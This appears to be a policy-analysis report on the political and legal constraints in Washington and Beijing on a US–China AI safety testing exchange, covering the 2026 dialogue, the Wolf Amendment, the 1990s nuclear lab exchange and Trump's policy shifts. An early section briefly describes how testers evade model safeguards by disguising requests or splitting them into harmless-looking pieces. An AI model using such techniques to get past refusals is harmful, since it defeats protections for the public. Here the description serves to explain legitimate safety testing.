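# Domestic political constraints on US–China cooperation in AI safety testing

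## What a testing exchange would involve and where the talks stand

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an official dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence, and the US government expects the two sides to use it to compare how they test AI models before release. Whether that happens depends on politics and law inside each country as well as on diplomacy. The domestic constraints are the US president's changing preferences, Congress, export controls, Chinese secrecy rules, and each side's suspicion that the other's laboratories work for the military. Which parts of an exchange they limit depends on what the testing involves and what the two governments have promised each other so far.

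AI safety testing means checking whether an AI model can do serious harm, or help someone do it, and whether its safeguards hold. The talks concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, so a government that wants to test one before release needs the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to cooperate.

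### How testers examine a model

Testers begin by choosing a harm, such as a break-in at a power company or the making of a poison, and then give the model tasks that a person would have to master to cause it. They may compare its answers with those of experts, or check whether beginners get further with the model than without it. They then test the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters, and the testers try to get past both, for instance by disguising a request or splitting it into pieces that look harmless.

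A model's test score depends a good deal on how hard the testers try. The same model does better with better tools, more attempts and more careful instructions, so a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. A government that receives a score from a foreign laboratory therefore learns little unless it also knows how the test was run.

The US government already does some testing of this kind. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, has worked with the national laboratories to assess how much models made by Anthropic, an American developer, could help someone seeking a nuclear or radiological weapon. They do this in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis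 of the agencies that would have to take part in US–China talks. The work is secret because examiners must know the right answer to judge whether a model's answer is dangerously close to it, and because a list of well-chosen questions would itself reveal which steps are hard. Some of the work can still be shared. NNSA and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that flag worrying conversations about nuclear matters, and are sharing the method behind them with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

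### Methods, results and access

A testing exchange is any arrangement by which American and Chinese bodies share test methods, test results or access to models. Some of these require the sharing side to give up much more than others.

Sharing methods means explaining how to build a test, including how to choose tasks, how many attempts to allow, and how to tell real ability from a memorised answer. Much of this is already in published papers. Sharing the test questions themselves is harder. Once a developer has them, its model can learn the answers in training, and the test would then no longer measure real ability.

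Sharing results means telling the other side what a particular model did. This could warn them of a danger, for example if one government found that a widely used model could plan an attack its developer had ruled out. It would also reveal a weakness before anyone had repaired it, along with some of what the tester fears.

The most far-reaching form of exchange would give foreign testers access to the models themselves. Testers might question a model before its release, work with a version whose safeguards the developer has switched off, or examine the trained parameters directly. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse. Anyone who can put enough questions to a model can train another model on the answers, a practice known as distillation, and American complaints about Chinese distillation are already among the grievances that make the subject sensitive. An access deal would also benefit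 China more than the United States. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and test them, so American testers can examine those without asking Beijing, whereas the strongest American models are closed. China would therefore gain access it now lacks, while the United States would mainly get an earlier look at models it could soon download anyway.

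What the tests cover matters as much as how much the two governments share. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start technical exchange, since neither government wants such weapons to reach third parties and China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists this kind of misuse. Hacking is a harder subject because each government suspects the other of doing it. Common interest is a fair reason to start with weapons risks, but the NNSA case weakens it. The two governments' interests overlap most plainly on nuclear weapons, yet the tests in that area are also among the most secret, and what remains to share may be fairly general advice.

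The natural American partner in an exchange would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Asia Society considers it the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. Five big developers, including OpenAI and Google, let CAISI examine their models under voluntary agreements, but it has no power to license a model or block its release. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and could conceivably act as a go-between. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, represents China in international talks on AI safety.

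### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council led the American side together with the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China sent officials from its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement does not call for testing AI models, but Asia Society, writing before the September 2026 summit, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

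The Geneva channel ended with the change of president in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the channel and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models, or authority over them, took part. That is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that an incoming president with no interest in such talks could have dropped them whoever took part.

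Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no parallel statement. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), had come out two days earlier and opened with stability and confidence for businesses and consumers. Asia Society took the American silence as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. The silence could as easily have reflected reluctance, since Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

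In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments planned to meet before Xi's autumn visit to the United States. The talks would be the first on AI under the Trump administration. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing after the May summit and also drawing on Reuters, observed that trade negotiators on both sides were now doing most of the coordination on AI, whereas diplomats had run the Geneva round. They thought this was practical because the trade teams met often and had a channel that worked. They also expected the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls as a result.

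### The September agreement

The United States and China discussed AI in their trade consultations, as the Fudan analysts had predicted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for the eighth round on the weekend before Xi's visit. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

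Four days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry gave more detail. Its spokesman described the New York exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A state television report on the same briefing, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, identifies Bessent and He Lifeng as the leads for their sides. The ministry did not mention a testing body on either side.

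Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the outcome, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, and China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which match almost clause for clause. Both governments announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, which makes sense if New York counts as the first.

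The two governments' announcements differ slightly. The White House called the new body the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that American officials maintained the two sides had agreed on the new term, but the State Council's announcement called the body the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also put the next round in November. The difference in names matters only if the two sides also mean different things by them. "Super intelligence" ordinarily refers to systems far beyond human ability, so officials who took it literally could argue that today's models fall outside the talks, though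 nothing public suggests that anyone has done so.

For a testing exchange the more important point is one on which the two texts agree. Neither passage mentions testing.

The incident channel is the more concrete half of the agreement, but few of its details are settled. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Settling those points might indirectly lead to cooperation on testing, since two governments can hardly agree on what counts as a serious incident without some common way of measuring what a model can do. With no major breakthrough at the summit, analysts quoted in CBS News'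 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued it for the working groups it created.

### The speech, the summit and the missing round

Bessent publicly raised testing on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed, but the testing exchange only as something Washington expected. No Chinese statement from September or from Shenzhen repeats that expectation.

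The phrase "best practices" is also narrow. It covers methods, and the reported remarks do not mention results or access to models. The US is also unlikely to share one part of its method with China, a classified benchmark of hacking ability. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 directs national security agencies and CAISI to build the benchmark, which will determine which models the government should examine most closely. Developers may volunteer those models for review up to 30 days before release. Asia Society explains that the benchmark is classified out of concern that published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations.

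Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and amid new friction over American chip restrictions (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and wanted the technology to remain under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump named super intelligence as a field for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The readout does not mention testing or a round of the dialogue.

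Trump claimed somewhat more in an interview with NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. The report is weak evidence of an agreement because it gives only Trump's version, second-hand, and the Chinese readout has no equivalent.

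EconoTimes still listed the round promised for November as due on the 17th. On the 23rd, the think tank Brookings held an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), billed as a discussion of how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel. A day later, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, with a note that still gave November for the next session. Abiri argues that an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and that the logical next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He evidently did not think the governments had reached that topic.

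As of 5 December 2026, there is no known public report that the round took place, or of who attended or whether anyone raised testing. It may still have taken place. The Chinese Commerce Ministry waited several days before describing the New York talks as an AI dialogue, and it did not disclose a 13 November video meeting of the new US–China Board of Trade until 19 November. Officials could have met just as quietly around the Shenzhen summit, for which Bessent planned to travel to China. But more than two weeks have passed since the summit, which is longer than either of those delays. The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

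### What the two governments have agreed

Both governments have confirmed in writing that they have a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, that its next session was due in November, and that they will set up a channel for incidents. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which Biden made, adds one shared principle. Everything else on record comes from one side only. Bessent announced the exchange of testing practices in a speech, Trump announced the minimal guardrails in an interview, and the White House reported the shared use of the term "super intelligence". No public document commits either government to share test results or to give the other's testers access to a model.

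## What makes a political constraint durable

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could fail because a president loses interest or because a law forbids part of it. A president can change his mind in a day, and his successor may think differently, but a law usually stays in force until Congress repeals it. Anyone planning for cooperation therefore needs to know how long each obstacle is likely to last as well as how much it blocks.

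A durable constraint is a limit that would survive a change of president or ruling party unless someone else acted to remove it. A contingent constraint is one that the current leadership could lift alone, or that would lapse when that leadership leaves office. Durability is separate from strength. A president's refusal to deal with China on AI stops an exchange completely, but it is contingent. A law that makes an agency report its employees' trips to China is only a minor burden, though it may last for decades.

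Three questions help to tell a durable constraint from a fragile one. The first is who can lift it. Sometimes one person can do so by announcing it, and sometimes several bodies that disagree with each other have to consent. The second is whether it lapses unless someone renews it. If it does, its supporters have to act to keep it, whereas a constraint with no expiry date stays until its opponents remove it. The third is who would suffer politically for lifting it. An official with full authority to end a restriction may still leave it in place to avoid blame for any later scandal.

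### How many actors must agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. He argues that policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. An extra veto player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference, so counting veto players can be misleading. For example, a law may last for a generation because two bodies disagree about repealing it, even though three that all wanted it gone could repeal it quickly.

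American limits on dealing with China take several legal forms. The table ranks them roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. An appropriations rider is a condition attached to a yearly spending law.

| Legal form | Who must act to undo it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | The president | It binds no successor |
| Executive order | The president, by signing another order | It stays in force |
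| Agency mandate | The head of the department, or Congress if a statute sets the mandate | It stays in force |
| Regulation | The agency, usually after White House review and public comment | It stays in force |
| Appropriations rider | The House, the Senate and the president, in the next spending law | It expires |
| Statute | The House, the Senate and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over his veto | It stays in force |

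A president can revoke an executive order very quickly and without anyone's consent. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) recounts that Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. A regulation takes longer to undo, because the agency normally has to publish its proposal, answer comments and give reasons that a court will accept, although American law exempts rules on foreign affairs from much of this. The durability of an agency's mandate varies widely, because a secretary can rewrite a mandate set by an earlier secretary but not one set by Congress.

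The durability of appropriations riders is the hardest to judge. Repealing a statute requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so any of the three can block repeal. A rider formally needs all three to agree to it again every year, and any of them could end it by refusing. But the rider is part of a bill that funds whole departments. A president who wanted to remove it would have to threaten to leave those departments unfunded, and few riders matter enough to a president to justify that.

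### Durability in law and in politics

The table measures legal durability, which depends on how many actors must formally consent to remove a limit. Political durability depends on how much the people in charge stand to lose by lifting or ignoring it. A limit can be durable in one sense but not the other. In 2011, officials at the White House science office kept meeting their Chinese counterparts even though an act of Congress prohibited it. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories have not worked together since 1999, even though for some years the Chinese side asked for little more than a suitably worded letter to resume cooperation.

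### The Wolf Amendment

Since April 2011, Congress has restricted what NASA may do with China through a rider named after Frank Wolf, then a Republican congressman from Virginia. The version for fiscal year 2026 bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using the year's money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorises the activity (Congressional Record, 2026). It also bars NASA from spending money on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites.

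The original text had no other exception. The current text also lets either agency proceed if it consults the FBI and then certifies that the activity poses no risk of passing China any technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that it will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send this certification to the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, along with the agenda, main participants, place and date.

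Mike Gold, who chaired a federal advisory committee on commercial space, argued on a panel reported by The Space Review that these steps are common sense and don't amount to a prohibition. That is a fair reading of the text. But certifying "no risk" is a lot to ask of an official, and according to the same report, NASA's work with China had kept to fields such as aviation and Earth science.

The rider took effect quickly in 2011. NASA suspended its only active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on geodynamics, and its working groups with the Chinese space agency stopped meeting, according to Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011).

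The same sentence of the law also applied to OSTP, but its officials took part in two US–China dialogues in Washington in May 2011, one of them on innovation policy. That September, the Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011) defended their participation, arguing that the president alone decides who speaks for the United States to a foreign government and on what subjects, and that Congress cannot use its control of money to take that choice away.

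The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, disagreed three weeks later. Its *Office of Science and Technology Policy--Bilateral Activities with China* (2011) found that OSTP had broken both the rider and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not provided. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China* reported that the amount involved was $3,500. In November a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2011) held a hearing on the matter.

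Each opinion came from a branch of government with a stake in the answer. The Justice Department's view covers negotiations and the preparation they need, so if it holds, officials could probably argue that discussing how each country tests its models counts as diplomacy. That argument would be harder to make for regular joint testing by technical staff, or for handing over equipment or data, because the opinion accepts that Congress has significant powers over foreign commerce.

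Congress has kept the Wolf Amendment through the presidencies of Barack Obama, Trump and Biden and into Trump's second term, even though its legal form should make it fragile. Both Democrats and Republicans have defended it. Bill Nelson, Biden's NASA administrator, told a House subcommittee that he supported keeping the rider and thought its wording was adequate, SpaceNews reported. The House passed the 2026 spending package containing the rider by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

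Other riders fared much worse in the same negotiations. House Democrats say in *Democrats Eliminate Every Single Extreme Republican Policy Rider from Appropriations Package* that they got more than 140 provisions removed that Republicans had tried to attach, though this is a party boasting about its own work. A party has reason to fight a new rider it hates, but hardly anyone in Congress gains by fighting an old one that restricts dealings with China. A 2027 spending bill before the House in May 2026 kept the China rider's text and section number unchanged (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

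A rule that Congress has to re-enact every year can be a durable constraint, although a strict reading of the definition would exclude it. Once both parties routinely renew a rider, as they have with one restriction since 2011, the effort falls on whoever wants to remove it, much as it would with a statute. A bill in the current U.S. Congress would make that restriction permanent.

The rider has a large gap for AI testing because it does not name the Commerce Department, which leaves Commerce's CAISI free to meet Chinese testers. Another section of the 2026 law only requires Commerce to give the appropriations committees a quarterly report on its employees' official travel to China. OSTP would need either a certification or the Justice Department's 2011 argument to hold such meetings.

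### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The laboratory exchange of the 1990s resembles an AI testing exchange more closely than anything NASA did. It brought together technical staff from secretive institutions to work on dangers that both governments recognised. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to arrange scientific contacts between the American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads.

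The American managers of the lab-to-lab programme kept it narrow. Nancy Prindle, who ran Sandia's part of it, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that the work began with arms control and nonproliferation, that no American money went to China, and that officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised it. The main project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998 of how to guard and account for nuclear material. China was to provide a vault, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans were to bring sensors, an alarm display and accounting software.

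Some subjects still proved too sensitive. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint analysis of seismic signals from mining, which would have helped monitor the nuclear test ban. The Chinese institute that had conducted the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. Testers of AI models could face the same difficulty if a shared measurement unintentionally revealed something about a secret system.

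The exchange collapsed in 1999. The House had set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate transfers of missile and space technology to China. In October 1998 the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories, and it concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, adopted the report, according to the Congressional Research Service. American agencies and members of Congress then discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, and Beijing also broke off contact.

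Much of the public account of what followed comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he accepts that there was espionage. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information and had probably developed its weapons faster as a result. The panel judged it more likely that China had used the information to adapt its own designs than to copy American ones.

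The case against the exchange is much weaker. The evidence that started the investigation reached the CIA in 1995, and the programme's workshops began in 1996, so they cannot have been the source. However, visits between the laboratories went back to the 1970s. A Livermore paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), maintained that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Livermore was one of the laboratories under suspicion, but Prindle had described the same close supervision a year earlier, before the scandal.

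The attempt to resume cooperation matters most for understanding durability. By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, wrote to General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the Chinese weapons programme, that the United States was willing to resume cooperation. Qian wanted him to add that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because officials still believed the Cox Report's insinuations.

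The committee had never properly examined that point. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the committee listed alleged losses without weighing them against what the United States had gained from scientific contact. For example, AFSA, the American diplomats' association, notes that earlier visits to China's test site had helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

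Qian had his own reasons for insisting. Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that the report had also done great damage in China, where much of the public believed it and came to look down on the scientists who had built the country's weapons. Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchange, but his administration did not put the two conditions in writing either. Hecker thinks the exchange has still not recovered.

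Hecker mentions no statute that prevented a revival. By his account, a few executive-branch officials could have met Qian's terms in any of those years, which makes the constraint contingent under the definition as written. Yet it outlasted the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama presidencies. "Could lift alone" therefore has to mean that a leader could withstand the political consequences of lifting the limit, as well as having the authority to lift it. Hecker is an advocate of the exchange and may underrate other obstacles, but his story of the letter is specific and doesn't make either government look good.

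Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear bodies resumed. In 2005 the American laboratories held another demonstration of nuclear safeguards in Beijing, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped secure radioactive sources near the venues. The political damage was tied to the weapons laboratories and to the name "lab-to-lab", which officials told Hecker's Chinese colleagues not to use. Much the same technical work could continue between other institutions under another name.

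### The Science and Technology Agreement

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It is an executive agreement, so the president can renew it or let it lapse without a vote in Congress. Successive governments usually extended it for five years at a time. The first Trump administration was the last to renew it in full before it lapsed, the South China Morning Post reported. The Biden administration agreed to two six-month extensions while it negotiated new terms, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

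On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Trump returned to office, the United States and China signed a protocol that revived their science and technology cooperation agreement. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the new version covers only basic research and excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. An Associated Press report, reprinted by The Watch as *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*, lists artificial intelligence among those technologies. The United States also strengthened its interagency review of current and future projects.

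The exclusion makes it hard for officials to use the agreement as the legal basis for a testing exchange, though it does not make AI testing unlawful. They would have to rely on something else, such as the SI Dialogue. They might argue that measuring the dangers of a finished model is different from developing the technology. That argument is reasonable, but the agencies that review projects would have ample opportunity to reject it.

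The agreement now runs for five years from August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the narrower scope would outlast his presidency by about seven months unless the two governments changed it. The scope has survived one change of president, since the State Department published the text in April 2025, when Trump was back in office. It is less durable than the Wolf Amendment because the two governments can amend the agreement without Congress, or make a separate arrangement for AI without changing the agreement.

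This case also shows that cooperation is more exposed to delay than restriction is. When negotiations overran in 2024, the agreement lapsed without anyone having to cancel it, as the Geneva talks on AI did a few months later. Renewing the agreement required the consent of both governments, whereas Congress could renew the Wolf Amendment on its own. The amendment also restricted how the agreement could be carried out, because the 1979 text names OSTP as the American coordinating body, and since 2011 the amendment has forbidden OSTP to coordinate with China unless an exception applies.

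### Why China needs a different test

A test based on changes of president or ruling party is of little use in China, where the Communist Party has governed since 1949 and no term limit requires Xi, its leader since 2012, to step down. Nearly every Chinese constraint would count as contingent if the test were applied literally, because the leadership could lift almost any of them on its own. The test would also be very little help in predicting when the leadership might do so.

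By Tsebelis's reasoning, a system in which one small group holds the only decisive veto can change policy fast, and Chinese technology policy has done so in 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments on the May summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes how Chinese officials changed their view of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released only to selected organisations. They at first treated it as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Then, under the same leaders, they began to worry that such systems could leave Chinese networks exposed, which gave them a reason to want common practices on AI safety.

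Leaders in Beijing do not always use their freedom to act. Lee also relates that when Washington opened the way for sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese AI companies wanted, Beijing delayed the purchases while officials argued about dependence on American technology. She sees this as a dispute between security officials and those who put development first. Neither camp has a formal veto, but each can slow a decision until someone senior settles the dispute. Outsiders can rarely tell which side has won until the policy changes.

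For China, a constraint is better called durable if officials would keep applying it after the leadership came to favor an exchange, unless a top leader ordered that particular rule changed. The three questions still apply, with some adjustment. Who can lift a limit depends on rank, since a ministry may be able to waive one rule while another needs Xi's approval. Expiry dates still matter, and some Chinese measures have them. At the time of the May summit, for example, Beijing had suspended its export controls on rare earths only until November 2026. Officials bear the political risk rather than election candidates, and an official who approves a disclosure that later looks like a leak has much to lose.

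The laboratory exchange is evidence that Chinese constraints can last in this sense. Beijing broke off contact in 1999 under Jiang Zemin and kept refusing it after Hu Jintao replaced him as party leader in 2002, even though relations with Washington had improved and Hu Side wanted to resume the work. A different limit followed the next change of leader. Hecker recalls that from 2013 Chinese participants in his later, unofficial meetings could seldom travel abroad, so he and his colleagues held most of the meetings in China.

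## What depends on the president

The president's attitude is the American constraint most likely to change. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 with no interest in talking to China about the risks of AI, but agreed to do so sixteen months later. How long the SI Dialogue is likely to last depends partly on why he changed his mind. If he was alarmed by new AI models, his successor could share that concern. If he mainly wanted calm trade relations, a new tariff dispute could end the dialogue.

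### The position in 2025

In January 2025, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued publicly that Trump should work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as earlier leaders had done for nuclear weapons (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025)). He also advised the incoming team to continue the Geneva talks. He recalled that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested (the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)).

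Soon after revoking Biden's main order on AI, Trump directed senior officials to end every measure Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

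The White House set out its wider policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treated AI as a race that the United States had to win. On China, the plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for diplomats to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that write rules for AI. It also assigned CAISI to assess frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration already accepted that the government should test frontier models, but it had no plan to work with Chinese testers.

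One passage of the plan brought American policy closer to China's by praising open models for their "geostrategic value". In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) use this passage to argue that Washington would contradict itself by pressing Beijing to restrict such models.

Even then, a few people thought Trump might change his mind. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that his taste for bilateral deals could lead to an agreement on AI safety. He had once spoken of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", which they took as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. Sullivan had also thought a grand bargain possible, because Trump likes to deal with strong leaders of big countries (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, The Wire China, 2026).

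By spring 2026 the administration was considering safety evaluations and reports on risky models. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* pointed out that much of this had been in the Biden-era rules Trump removed. Trump agreed to talks with China in May, signed an order on AI security in June and approved the SI Dialogue in September.

### Why he changed course

Most accounts begin with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Within weeks, American and Chinese officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. The timing supports this view, since the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since Geneva (Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting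 U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*). Officials also gave this reason at the time, before there was a result to justify.

Alarm explains the officials' behaviour better than Trump's. On 21 May, two days after Beijing confirmed the talks, he called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. In September, American developers sounded much more worried. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced they were slowing development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump still maintained that the country needed no new guardrails. It looks as though his officials pursued talks because Mythos alarmed them and he let them go ahead.

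The trade truce is another possible explanation. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the May summit as a maintenance check on the two countries' 2025 truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) similarly says that Beijing wanted to extend the truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. The two presidents expected to meet as many as four times in 2026, and a dialogue on AI is easy to announce at a summit. But the truce had held for months before AI was on the agenda, so the truce alone can't explain the timing.

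In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He later announced a proposal for incident alerts and an expected exchange of testing practices. On 20 November he reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would extend the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons, although the Chinese readout records only Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control.

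Bessent was also involved in AI policy at home. He does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him, and he warned Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, that Mythos could affect the financial sector (Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026)). He could therefore raise that concern with He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart in the trade talks. But his influence had limits. In late September, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that he was a candidate to lead AI policy across the government. Three days later, *Trump Nixes Bessent As AI Czar, Now the Hunt Continues* (Clark, 2026) reported that Trump had turned him down.

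The evidence is weakest for the idea that a change of advisers changed the policy. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, had dismissed warnings about AI as the product of a "doomer industrial complex". He moved to an advisory council earlier in 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. The White House became more cautious at about the same time. However, Sacks himself stopped the order on 21 May. According to a senior official in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*, he called Trump and told him he was making a mistake.

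Sacks evidently kept his access to the president after losing his post, and he had allies among the staff who remained. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), citing Politico, described three camps in the West Wing, one of which wanted lighter regulation to help American companies compete with China. Trump still signed an order on 2 June, so Sacks had only delayed the change. In September, Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026), whose title refers to the podcast Sacks co-hosts, still called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley "remarkably durable".

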